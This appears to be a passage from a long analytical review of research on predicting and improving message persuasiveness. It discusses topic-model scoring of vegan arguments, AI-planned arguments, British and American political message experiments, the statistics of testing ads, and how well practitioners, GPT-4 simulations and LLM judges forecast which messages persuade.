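The simplest explanation is that the changes were too small. In the theme experiment, GPT-4 could add the theme to arguments that had little of it. But the top originals already scored well, and Saenger and colleagues found it hard to produce versions with higher predicted scores. They describe the remaining differences as often small. A small predicted gain should produce a small real gain, even if every theme works as well in the top arguments as in the others.

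The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. If one unit of score equals one unit on the Bradley–Terry model's log-odds scale, adding a full unit of the best theme would raise an argument's win rate against its source from 50% to about 53%. Detecting that reliably would take about 2,200 choices, but only about 400 of the 510 involved a synthesised argument. The interval of 44.3% to 53.1% makes a large improvement unlikely but is consistent with a small one. To show that the themes had become less effective, the researchers would need to compare the real gain per unit of predicted gain in the two experiments.

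The predicted gains were also unstable. The original method for finding a new argument's loadings stopped after 100 steps, often before it had converged, so the loadings depended slightly on random starting values and on which other arguments were processed at the same time. When the researchers used a method that did converge, only 17 of the 30 synthesised arguments and 10 of the 15 emphasised ones still met the selection criteria, compared with 87 of the 100 rewrites in the theme experiment.

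There is no evidence in the figures that the 13 synthesised arguments that no longer qualified caused the poor result. The 17 that still qualified won 46.7% of their choices against their sources. Since the overall rate was 48.5%, the other 13 won about 51%. That difference is well within chance, but there is no sign that the more accurate predicted scores helped to pick winners among these arguments.

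Luck also affected which originals counted as the best. If all 1,309 arguments had been equally convincing, and each had appeared in exactly eight choices, about 46 would have won at least seven by chance, close to the 45 that the researchers selected. Some arguments were more convincing than others, since their themes predicted their scores, but the top 45 probably included many that had been lucky.

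However, luck can't explain why the new arguments failed to win. Originals that had scored well by luck would tend to do worse with new readers, which should have made them easier to beat. But luck does mean that the arguments in the experiment were good but not reliably the best in the collection, so we can learn little from the results about the very best arguments.

Qualities that the model doesn't measure may matter more. If the scores are roughly normal, the top 45 averaged about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. With an R² of 0.26, themes and length would account for only about 0.6 of that. The other 1.6 would come from luck and qualities outside the model, such as a clear structure or a vivid example. The luck wouldn't carry over to new readers, but the other qualities would, and GPT-4 may have lost some of them when it combined two arguments. The selection rule couldn't detect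 such a loss because it compared only predicted scores. A synthesised argument could pass with slightly more of the right themes even if it was worse in every other way.

So the themes' effects may not have changed, because small predicted gains, partly cancelled by lost qualities, would produce the same results. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the same amount of one theme to mediocre arguments and to excellent ones, and testing both groups on enough readers. Either way, selecting the highest predicted scores from 820 new drafts did not produce arguments that beat their sources.

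### How much could length explain?

Adding a theme to an argument often makes it longer, and removing one often makes it shorter. Readers tended to prefer longer arguments, so length alone might explain some of the theme experiment's result. The regression controlled for length, but the comparison between rewritten and original arguments did not, and Saenger and colleagues don't report how long the rewrites were.

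A rough calculation suggests that the resource theme's estimated effect is too small to explain the whole result. A win rate of 69.7% corresponds to a gap of 0.83 on the log-odds scale. If that scale again matches the standardised scores, adding three full units of the theme would produce a gap of only 0.40 and a win rate of about 60%. About 84 extra characters, or 14 words, would make up the difference. The match between the scales is an assumption, so this doesn't prove that length was responsible.

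It is also unclear whether length itself makes an argument more persuasive, since longer arguments may contain more reasons. A better test would have GPT-4 add the animal-rights theme, which predicts lower scores in the model. If those rewrites lost to their originals despite being longer, the theme would be the likely cause. Length or added detail would be the better explanation if the rewrites won.

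Length is less likely to explain why the synthesised arguments failed to beat their sources. Combining two arguments usually makes a longer text, which should have helped. If the synthesised arguments were longer than their sources, winning only 48.5% of choices is a worse result than it looks. Extra length might explain part of their success in the tournament.

### The average effect as a guide to the best argument

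Even if Saenger and colleagues estimated every average effect perfectly, the averages would still be a poor guide to the best argument. The effect of the resource theme is an average over a collection in which 87% of arguments had less than two units of it, so most of the evidence concerns what happens when an argument goes from little of the theme to somewhat more. The average doesn't show whether a campaign that starts from an excellent argument about resources should add still more of the theme or combine it with health.

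The averages can also hide interactions. Four themes, including climate change, had average effects close to zero, but mentioning climate change could strengthen arguments that also discuss personal responsibility and weaken arguments about animal suffering. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* criticises researchers for concluding from a narrow interval around zero that a feature doesn't matter.

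An AMCE averages over readers, and strong preferences count for more than weak ones, so it can be negative even when most people like the feature. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) includes this warning about its own estimates. Suppose 60% of readers are 5 percentage points more likely to choose an argument that mentions animal rights, while the other 40% are 20 points less likely. The average effect is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 points, although a majority prefers the argument that mentions them.

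Whether a campaign should avoid such a theme depends on its audience and aim. A charity that hopes to convert a small number of people may care mostly about those who are already sympathetic, and the moral arguments that did badly on average might work well with them. We can't tell from the average preferences of the 1,036 MTurk workers. The best themes for veganism also may not be the best for other topics.

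### Later attempts to find better texts

Since AutoPersuade, researchers have disagreed about whether to look for the single best text. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, argue against it. Their example is a university teacher who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description appears twice in the university's records, so the teacher can't estimate the effect of one exact text. Even if the teacher could identify the best description, other courses couldn't use it.

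Neither objection applies fully to a campaign, which can show the same argument to thousands of people, measure the effect, and keep using whichever works best. But it can't test every possible argument, so it still needs some way to decide which ones to write.

Wibisono and Wang also doubt that topics are much help with this. A topic may not show a writer what to change, and it can miss qualities such as tone, formality and brevity that appear in texts on any topic. That is consistent with the results for the vegan arguments, where the ten themes left a large share of the variation in scores unexplained.

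They propose searching for the feature with the largest effect, without naming it in advance. A model learns to score each text on how strongly it displays some feature. It then compares the average outcome when texts shift towards high scores with the average when they shift towards low ones, holding the content fixed. After finding the feature with the largest difference, researchers read the highest- and lowest-scoring texts to work out what the feature is, and can revise a text to have more of it.

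This method could find useful qualities that a topic model misses. But it still maximises a difference between two averages, so it won't necessarily help anyone improve a text that is already excellent. Searching for the largest difference also risks the winner's curse. Researchers can get a fair estimate of the chosen feature's effect from fresh data, but the method doesn't establish that the feature is the most influential one. Wibisono and Wang use it mainly for exploration.

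*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with AutoPersuade, instead searched directly for better arguments. A language model planned each argument in three steps. Each step followed one of 100 combinations of subtopic and rhetorical structure, such as discussing the success of existing bans and opening with "For example". This allows a million different plans. Because the researchers specified each plan, they didn't have to infer an argument's features from the finished text.

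Their main case was an argument for banning single-use plastics. They generated about 5,000 arguments and had another language model, GPT-5-mini, make 50,000 pairwise comparisons. They then fitted a model that accounted for which subtopics appeared, the order of the steps, and how the steps combined. They used it to score all one million plans, then generated 250 new arguments from the 50 highest-scoring plans they had not yet tried.

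The researchers compared the new arguments with three other groups: arguments from plans picked at random, arguments from plans restricted to the three best subtopics (roughly what a topic model would recommend), and the top 5% of the original arguments. Longer arguments tended to win, so they only compared arguments whose lengths differed by at most five characters.

They repeated the exercise with three ways of turning the steps into a finished argument. In the strictest, the language model joined the steps almost word for word. In another it could rephrase them lightly, and in the third it could reorganise them freely.

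| How the steps became an argument | R² on held-out arguments | Wins against random plans | Wins against best-subtopic plans | Wins against the original top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined almost word for word | 0.76 | 78.7% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Lightly rephrased | 0.63 | 73.2% | 61.4% | 35.7% |
| Freely reorganised | 0.61 | 81.0% | 67.2% | 30.7% |

The last row shows the same pattern as the vegan arguments, but much more clearly. The model's R² was more than twice AutoPersuade's. The arguments it recommended easily beat those from random plans, yet they lost to the best originals more than two-thirds of the time. The interval for their win rate against the best originals, 25.1% to 36.6%, is too far below 50% to be due to chance.

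Bamberger and colleagues describe even these results as competitive, because they would expect a win rate below 5% if the model's rankings had failed to carry over to new plans. That benchmark seems too low, because a judge doesn't always choose the higher-ranked argument. An average argument may rank below nearly all of the top 5% and still win a fair number of individual comparisons. A new argument needs a win rate above 50% to be better than the best existing ones.

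The strictest method did achieve that, and nine of the ten highest-ranked arguments in that comparison were new. So a fitted model can sometimes lead to arguments that beat the best ones already known, at least as ranked by an AI judge. The strictest method probably succeeded because the plan determined nearly everything about the finished text. When the language model joined the steps word for word, 96% of the planned structures were still recognisable in the argument, compared with 63% when it reorganised them freely. With free reorganisation, knowing the order and structure of the steps added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. The best originals were probably good because of their writing rather than their plan.

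The 68% figure also has weaknesses. Joining the steps word for word can produce stilted prose, and the new arguments were compared only with the best originals written in the same way, not with the best of the more fluent ones. The top originals were also longer than the new arguments on average. Matching by length kept 102 of the 250 top originals in the comparison, and most of those excluded were long.

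Human readers might also disagree with the AI judge. In a separate check, 288 people compared 50 pairs of the original plastics arguments. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority in 72% of the pairs, while two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56% of the time. The judge was thus a reasonable guide to majority opinion, but nobody has asked people to compare the new arguments with the top originals.

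## British arguments and American advertisements: how far features predict effects

In the veganism study, themes and length together explained about a quarter of the differences in persuasiveness between arguments. The share may be that low because of the ten themes used, or because any list of features would have a similar limit. Two larger political studies help to distinguish these explanations, because the researchers estimated both how much messages differ in persuasiveness and how much of that difference the messages' features explain.

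Message variation is the spread of true effects across individual messages. Feature variation is the part of that spread explained by features that many messages share, such as a negative tone or an appeal to experts. A model that scores texts by such features can use only the feature variation, while a campaign that tests its messages can in principle use all of the message variation. If messages differ a lot in their effects and features explain little of the difference, testing will be useful and scoring will mostly disappoint.

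### 336 arguments built from 14 elements

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, chose 12 disputed British policies, including a sugar tax, fracking and nationalising the railways. They listed 14 rhetorical elements common in parliamentary debate, such as appeals to authority, moral appeals, metaphors, comparisons with other countries and ad hominem attacks on opponents' motives. For each combination of element and policy, they prepared one argument in favour and one against, 336 in total. They adapted politicians' speeches where they could and wrote the rest in the same style. Each argument used only one element, so the experiment can't show how elements work in combination.

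In June 2019, the polling company YouGov showed 3,317 people four pairs of arguments each. The arguments in each pair were about the same policy, and in half the pairs they took the same side. People picked the more persuasive argument or, 28% of the time, answered "about the same". The 13,268 answers gave each argument an average of 79 comparisons, about ten times as many as each veganism argument had.

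The researchers analysed these answers with an extended Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that one argument beats another depend on the difference between their strengths, with an allowance for ties, and each strength has three parts:

strength of argument j = δ (issue and side) + μ (element average) + νⱼ (leftover)

The issue part, δ, measures how readily people favour any argument on that side of that policy. It cancels out when the two arguments being compared are on the same side. Without it, the model would treat every argument for a popular policy as well made. The element average, μ, is how well arguments with that element do across all policies and both sides. The leftover, νⱼ, is everything else about the individual text, including how well its element suits the policy.

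This multilevel model treats the element averages and the leftovers as draws from normal distributions and estimates the widths of those distributions. Seventy-nine comparisons are too few to measure one argument precisely, but 336 arguments are enough to estimate how much arguments vary. The model also pulls each argument's estimate toward the average for its element, which is the same shrinkage that corrects a winner's curse.

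### How large each part is

The issue part is large. Arguments in favour did worst on fracking and best on nationalising the railways, a gap of roughly one unit of log-odds. The gap mostly reflects what people already thought of the policies.

The element averages differ much less. Appeals to authority had the highest average, with a 53% probability of being the strongest element, compared with 7% if the elements were equal. Ad hominem attacks and metaphors were clearly the weakest. The other elements were too close together to rank with much confidence.

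The leftover part is much larger than the differences between element averages. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for a sugar tax and among the least persuasive for extending surveillance powers.

Blumenau and Lauderdale show these parts in charts, but two results in their appendix allow a rough split. With the issue part removed, argument strengths have a standard deviation of 0.47 in same-side pairs. An argument that much stronger than its opponent would win about 47% of the time, lose 26% and tie otherwise. When arguments for and against a policy use the same element, their strengths have a correlation of 0.44. The model behind that correlation appears to leave out the element averages. If so, an element's general strength and its fit with the policy together account for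 about 44% of the variance, and the individual text accounts for the other 56%.

### Scoring a new argument when the leftover is large

A new argument's score is its issue part plus its element average. The model has to set the leftover to zero, its average value, because nobody has reacted to the text yet. Asking another 100,000 people about the existing arguments would make the element averages more precise but would not help estimate the new argument's leftover.

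Suppose element averages account for a quarter of the variance in strength, which is compatible with the 44% limit. The scores would then have a correlation of 0.5 with true strength. An argument whose element is one standard deviation better than average would truly be stronger than one with an average element only about 66% of the time. Much of the correlation would come from low scores for metaphors and personal attacks, so a writer who already avoids both would learn little about which of their drafts is best. The score depends only on the policy, the side and the element, so ten appeals to authority in favour of a sugar tax would all receive the same score.

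Better features might predict some of the remaining variation in persuasiveness. Blumenau and Lauderdale tested seven features, including readability, emotional language, factual language and whether a politician had supplied the text. Only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments doing somewhat better. The researchers' own arguments did as well as those adapted from Parliament.

Differences between audiences don't seem to be the main reason for the unexplained variation either. Argument strengths correlated at 0.94 between people with and without degrees, and at 0.79 between Leave and Remain voters. The correlation between Conservative and Labour voters was lower, at 0.46, so a party trying to win over its opponents' supporters should test its arguments on those voters.

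A model could also learn which elements suit which policies, but that takes data on each policy. When Gong and colleagues fitted their 55 features to debates on different topics, the features that predicted convincing arguments also varied by topic. Evidence and logical structure were predictive on most topics in one of their collections. Politeness was a strong predictor in the abortion debate, as was urgency in a debate about reporting a spouse. In another collection, no feature group was a consistently positive predictor. Some of these differences may be noise, since fitting many weights to many topics will produce a few large ones by chance.

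More precise averages are easier to obtain. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalysed the British data using language models' internal representations of the arguments. These representations contain enough information to reproduce each text, so the method can adjust for qualities that nobody coded by hand. Appeals to authority again ranked first and ad hominem attacks last. The effects of authority and of cost–benefit arguments were about the same size as before but were now statistically significant. The part of the model that adjusts for the text could in principle help to score new arguments, but the paper uses it only to isolate the elements' effects, and 336 texts would be little data to fit it on.

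### Tested arguments kept their advantage

The leftover variation would matter less if it appeared only when people were asked what they find persuasive. Blumenau and Lauderdale checked this in February 2020 with 6,600 new participants. For each policy, some people read the strongest arguments in favour and the weakest against, while others read the weakest in favour and the strongest against. Everyone then said whether they supported the policy.

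The choice of arguments changed support by 19 points for the sugar tax and by more than ten points for five other policies. The average across all 12 policies was about seven points in the researchers' multilevel analysis. Effects tended to be larger for policies where the two sets of arguments differed more in measured strength. The published test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.8 between that difference and the effect on support.

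The researchers chose these arguments by their measured strength, so the result supports testing messages more than it supports scoring them by their features. They also compared the best arguments with the worst, so the result doesn't show that the order among the best is right.

### Separating real differences from noise in 617 advertisements

British readers judged short texts written for an experiment. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes 617 video advertisements that 51 American campaigns tested through Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Across 146 experiments, Swayable randomly assigned more than 500,000 participants to watch either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

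Every candidate the advertisements supported was a Democrat. Four of the paper's eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, but the academics analysed the data independently and were free to publish any result. They also had data from every eligible experiment, so publication bias, where researchers or clients keep unwelcome results private, can't explain the findings.

As with the flu-vaccine messages, some of the differences between measured effects are due to chance. A random-effects meta-analysis separates this noise from τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. In its simplest form, it uses:

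variance of the measured effects = τ² + average sampling variance

If measured effects have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each has a standard error of 2, then τ² = 6.25 − 4 = 2.25 and τ = 1.5 points. The full method gives more weight to precise estimates. It also accounts for the control group shared by advertisements in the same experiment, since an unusual control group moves all their estimates together.

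Hewitt and colleagues obtained these results for vote choice, in percentage points:

| Elections | Mean true effect, μ (95% interval) | Standard deviation of true effects, τ (95% interval) | τ within the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 (1.60–2.94) | 1.42 (0.90–1.99) | 1.26 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 (0.86–1.51) | 0.47 (0.00–0.85) | 0.37 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 (0.69–1.00) | 0.34 (0.14–0.50) | 0.33 |

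The last column is the most relevant to a campaign choosing among its own advertisements, because it excludes differences between races and between groups of participants. For the smaller 2020 races, the interval in that column runs from 0 to 0.78, so the advertisements may have differed hardly at all or by a lot. Across all the elections and both outcomes (vote choice and the candidate's favourability), τ averaged about half of μ, so advertisements 50% better than average are common.

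The spread limits how much can be gained by choosing drafts with any score. The earlier example, in which the top scorer of 100 drafts beat the average draft by 1.8 points, used the 2018 spread. With the 2020 presidential spread, the gain would be only 0.4 points.

People usually know less about candidates in smaller races, so an advertisement can tell them more. Grow Progress' *Building a Downballot Testing Plan* gives a similar explanation for its own 2024 tests, in which the gap between fairly strong and fairly weak advertisements was about 40% wider in House races than in the presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues' two estimates for 2020 differ by a similar ratio. However, Grow Progress sells such tests, and smaller samples in House races would also widen the gap between raw results.

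### Features that worked in one election and not in the next

To find out whether features could predict the better advertisements, Hewitt and colleagues had students code each video for about 30 features drawn from academic theories and campaign staff. These included tone, emotion, the speaker's sex and party, the use of facts, production quality and how "pushy" the advertisement was. The researchers then regressed the measured effects on each feature, separately for each set of elections.

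They checked 39 cases in which a feature could have had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections where they tested it, and found such an effect in only one. Pushier advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in both sets of 2020 elections, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. Students also disagreed a good deal about which advertisements were pushy, so a campaign would have trouble applying the finding.

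Requiring a significant result in all three sets of elections is a demanding standard. If a feature truly helped in all three, and each test had a 50% chance of detecting it, all three tests would detect it only one time in eight. A mixture of significant and non-significant results therefore doesn't prove that voters responded differently in each election. But a consistently large effect would probably have been detected, and the archive shows no sign of one on vote choice.

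When Hewitt and colleagues put all their main features into one regression, the adjusted R² ranged from 0 to 0.32 for vote choice, depending on the election, and from 0.12 to 0.34 for favourability. They consider these values too small to be meaningful. That seems too harsh for the top of the range, since an R² of 0.32 means a correlation of 0.57, which would be useful for choosing among drafts. But these figures are in-sample, and a campaign would need the weights to work for new advertisements, probably in a new election.

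What persuades voters might change because they see each advertisement alongside the opponent's attacks and the week's news. Describing a candidate's experience, for example, may help most just after an opponent has questioned it. Campaigns also discard ideas they expect to fail, so a feature could look less important in the archive of finished advertisements than it would among rough drafts. As with the veganism themes, nobody assigned the features at random, so even a consistent pattern might not be causal.

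Swayable draws a similar conclusion from its 2025 tests. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says that the average performance of advertisements on each issue is not very useful, and that the top 10% persuade people whatever the issue. The first point fits the archive. The second is weaker evidence, because the winner's curse would make the top 10% look good on any issue.

### Why the better design on average can lose the next time

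The same instability appears outside elections. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of designing a message, such as stressing gains versus losses, or telling a story versus not telling one. In a typical meta-analysis, the average difference was a correlation of 0.10 between design and persuasion, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

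A writer who has to choose a design needs to know how often the better one on average will also be better in the next message. A confidence interval doesn't answer that question. It gives a plausible range for the average effect, and it becomes narrower as researchers add studies. A prediction interval gives a plausible range for the effect in one new case, so it also includes the variation between cases:

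95% prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. It approaches zero as more studies are added, but τ does not, so the prediction interval stays wide if the true effects vary.

Across 34 studies, for example, messages with a story had an average advantage of 0.067 over messages without one (confidence interval 0.028 to 0.105), so researchers can be fairly sure that stories help on average. But the prediction interval for a new case runs from −0.107 to 0.237, so the version without a story will sometimes be clearly better. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the version with a story would be more persuasive nearly four times in five.

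Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included zero. One exception was using more evidence, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.395. The other was a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something odd, such as a price in pennies, and immediately calls the offer a bargain. That result comes from only 14 studies and 1,106 people.

Specifying the circumstances hardly helped. When O'Keefe and Hoeken added one condition, such as messages being in print, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included zero. With two conditions, 211 of 214 did. These intervals draw on heavily overlapping data, since two of the meta-analyses supplied 63% of the 214, and many design choices had too few studies for this analysis. Subtler conditions might work better, but the obvious ones have not yet made the advice reliable.

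O'Keefe and Hoeken recommend that writers "play the odds" by using the design that does better on average. This advice is sensible when testing is impossible, because one design can be much more likely to do better even when the interval includes zero. It is less helpful to someone who wants the best possible message. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the benefits of several good design choices add up. In experiments on programmes for changing behaviour, combining methods has worked better than, worse than, or as well as using a single method.

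The average differences may also be too large, because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The median study had 161 participants, whereas reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780.

### When testing pays for itself

If a campaign can't use features to identify the best advertisement in advance, it can make several and test them. Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a Senate campaign should spend on making and testing advertisements. They assumed that producing an advertisement costs $15,000, that each survey participant costs $2.50, and that average advertising wins one net vote for every $200. They simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of the number of advertisements and the number of participants. The campaign always spent the rest of its media budget running the advertisement with the highest estimated effect.

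Producing more advertisements improves the best one available, but with diminishing returns. If τ is 0.51 of μ, the best of ten advertisements is on average 1.79 times as effective as a typical one. The best of 20 is 1.95 times as effective, but producing the extra ten costs another $150,000. Testing on more participants makes the campaign more likely to pick a good advertisement, but leaves less money for showing it.

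When τ was 0.51 times μ, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best by spending about 10% to 13% on testing, including the cost of producing the advertisements. If the advertisements hardly differed, campaigns did best by spending nothing on testing. If τ was about equal to μ, they did best by spending 13% to 17%.

A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 that untested advertising would win. A campaign with $5 million gained 15,197, on top of 25,000. Five times the budget brought nearly ten times the gain, so Hewitt and colleagues worry that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

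The simulation depends most on the assumption that survey effects shrink proportionally in the field. If two advertisements move survey answers by 1 and 2 points, their real effects might be 0.1 and 0.2 points, so one would still be twice as effective as the other. The assumption could fail if some advertisements have strong initial effects that soon fade while the effects of others last. If real effects varied as much relative to their mean as survey effects do, but the correlation between the two were only 0.5, choosing by survey would bring half the expected improvement.

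Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of this assumption. Such a test would require measuring many advertisements' effects in real campaigns. The review of 317 studies supports the assumption indirectly, because it found similar results for attitudes and behaviour, but the petition experiments are a reason for caution.

Results must also hold long enough for the campaign to use them, and the evidence on this is better. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. The simulation also assumes that each extra vote costs $200 however much the campaign spends, although viewers may tire of seeing the same advertisement repeatedly.

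### Small differences across millions of voters

A difference of a third of a point could still matter in a close election. O'Keefe and Hoeken argue that a small effect on a few voters can decide one, and Hewitt and colleagues make the same argument about advertisements that reach millions of people. If one advertisement is 0.34 points better than another in a survey, and only a tenth of that difference remains in the field, showing the better one to five million voters would still win about 1,700 more votes than showing them the other.

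But the campaign has to find the better advertisement first, and small differences are hard to measure. An average of 717 people viewed each presidential advertisement. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points after adjusting for party and other characteristics, estimates from samples of that size would have a correlation of only 0.34 with the true effects. Picking the top scorer of four advertisements would then yield one about 14% better than average. A feature model that achieved an R² of 0.32 on new advertisements would choose better than a test of this size.

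A campaign with $5 million could gain far more from testing. Testing 20 advertisements on 6,000 people each would cost $600,000 at the simulation's prices, including production. With the presidential figures for μ and τ, the correlation would rise to about 0.73, and the chosen advertisement would be about 54% better than average. The campaign would have 12% less to spend on showing it, but would still win roughly 36% more votes than if it spent the whole budget showing an untested advertisement.

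## Forecasts by campaign professionals and by language models

A list of features misses much of what makes one message more persuasive than another. Someone who reads the whole message might notice what the list leaves out, and campaigns pay consultants partly for that judgement. Researchers have tested how well professionals forecast persuasive effects and whether language models can do it more cheaply.

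### Professionals did barely better than chance

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, cited a poll in which 66% of Americans supported legalisation. According to a Yale University press release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, and then asked for their opinions on those issues.

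The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. Most of the practitioners (91%) said they were directly involved in developing messages, but neither long experience nor expertise in an issue made their forecasts meaningfully more accurate.

The public overestimated the messages' effects. After allowing for this, Broockman and his co-authors found that practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than the public. Practitioners seem to have a better sense of how hard persuasion is, but not of which messages will persuade. The study included only messages that somebody had thought good enough to publish, so practitioners may still be better at rejecting poor drafts.

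### How noise hides a good forecaster

Sampling noise in the measured effects limits how accurate any forecaster can appear, just as it limits a model's R². If the noise is unrelated to the forecasts:

apparent correlation = true correlation × √(τ² / (τ² + σ²))

The experiment produced 67,215 observations, at most about 390 per message. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each estimated effect (σ) is about 1.3 points. If the standard deviation of the true effects (τ) is one point, a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.62 with the estimates and would appear to order two messages correctly 71% of the time. If τ is half a point, those figures fall to 0.37 and 62%.

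If τ is one point, a forecaster whose true correlation was 0.6 would seem right about 62% of the time, and one whose true correlation was 0.2 would seem right 54% of the time. "Barely better than chance" therefore suggests little skill if the messages differed by that much. If they differed much less, a fairly good forecaster could also have scored barely better than chance. The noise is in the 172 estimates, so only more readers per message would reduce it, not more forecasts.

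### Simulating a survey with GPT-4

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave it a description of an imaginary respondent, the text that one group in the experiment had read, and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary respondents and averaged the answers for each group. The predicted effect was the treatment group's average minus the control group's.

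GPT-4's predictions for 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The version later published in *Nature*, with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants, also found a strong correlation. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it.

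Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Like shrinkage, halving all the predictions would not change their order.

GPT-4 seems to have done far better than Broockman's practitioners, but the two results are hard to compare because the *Nature* study compared GPT-4 with the average of many people's forecasts. Averaging partly cancels out individual errors, so a group can forecast fairly well even if almost nobody in it can. For example, if each person's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.1 with the true effects, and any two people's forecasts had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the average forecast of 100 people would have a correlation of 0.41 with the true effects.

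The practitioners also had to predict the effects of similar messages, many of them on the same issue. The 70 experiments covered many topics, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

### A high correlation can hide a bad choice

An invented example shows why. Three experiments each test three messages, and a forecaster predicts all nine effects in percentage points:

| Experiment | Real effects of messages A, B and C | Forecast effects of A, B and C |
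|---|---|---|
| A policy few people know | 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9 |
| A moderately familiar policy | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| A policy on which most people have firm views | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Across all nine messages, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real effects. The correlation is high because most of the variation in effects comes from how familiar people are with each policy, and the forecaster accounts for people being easier to persuade about unfamiliar ones. But in every experiment, the forecaster gives the highest score to the least persuasive message. A campaign has already chosen its issue, so knowing which issues are easier doesn't help it choose between drafts.

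The overall correlation combines two kinds of accuracy. Between-experiment accuracy is how well the forecasts predict each experiment's average effect. Within-experiment accuracy is how well they predict which messages in an experiment do better or worse than its average. If b is the share of variance that lies between experiments, and it is the same for forecasts and real effects, then:

overall correlation = b × (between-experiment correlation) + (1 − b) × (within-experiment correlation)

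In the example, b is 0.94, the between-experiment correlation is 1 and the within-experiment correlation is −1. If b were 0.85 and the between-experiment correlation were 0.95, a within-experiment correlation of 0.28 would give an overall correlation of 0.85. GPT-4's within-experiment accuracy may be much better than that, but the overall correlation isn't enough to establish this.

Megastudies are closer to a campaign's task of choosing between messages, because each one tests many treatments for the same purpose. The *Nature* study included 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower there than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Part of the drop may be noise, since treatments in a megastudy often differ little in their true effects. For anyone choosing between similar messages, these lower correlations are a better guide to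 GPT-4's accuracy than the main archive's 0.85.

Combinations of features, which matter most for improving an already strong message, may be especially hard to forecast. *The AI interviewer* describes an earlier attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are harder to detect in human samples too, so the model's limitations may not explain the whole gap.

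### AI judges on Change My View

Some researchers ask a language model directly whether a message is persuasive, instead of using it to simulate a survey. They often test the model's judgments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". Deltas are closer to a measure of persuasion than ratings of how convincing a message is, but there is no control group, and the posters have asked to hear the other side.

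Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, paired 3,016 replies that had changed the original poster's view with replies to the same posts that had not. They showed each reply separately to eight language models, which were asked to play the original poster and say whether the reply had changed their view. Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was the most accurate.

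Some of the models accepted far too many replies and others too few. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80%, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 33%. Adjusting the threshold for a "yes" could correct this, but it wouldn't change how a model ranks the replies, which also differed from people's preferences. Replies that used more words not found in the original post did better with people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no relationship) and worse with the models (0.91). A writer who used such a model to choose replies would tend to pick ones that stay close to the original post. The models also agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so averaging several models' judgements would leave many of the errors in place.

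Asking a model to rate both replies and pick the higher scorer is closer to what a message writer needs. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 807 pairs. Five language models rated each reply from 1 to 10, and they picked the successful reply 54% to 57% of the time without seeing the original post and 59% to 62% of the time when they saw it. The best method had a model write an analysis of six persuasion strategies in each reply, such as justification and attacks on reputation, and score each strategy. A small neural network trained on other pairs then combined the scores and picked the successful reply 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the model.

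Asking models which of two replies was better failed because they tended to choose whichever came second. Anyone who uses an AI judge to compare messages should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

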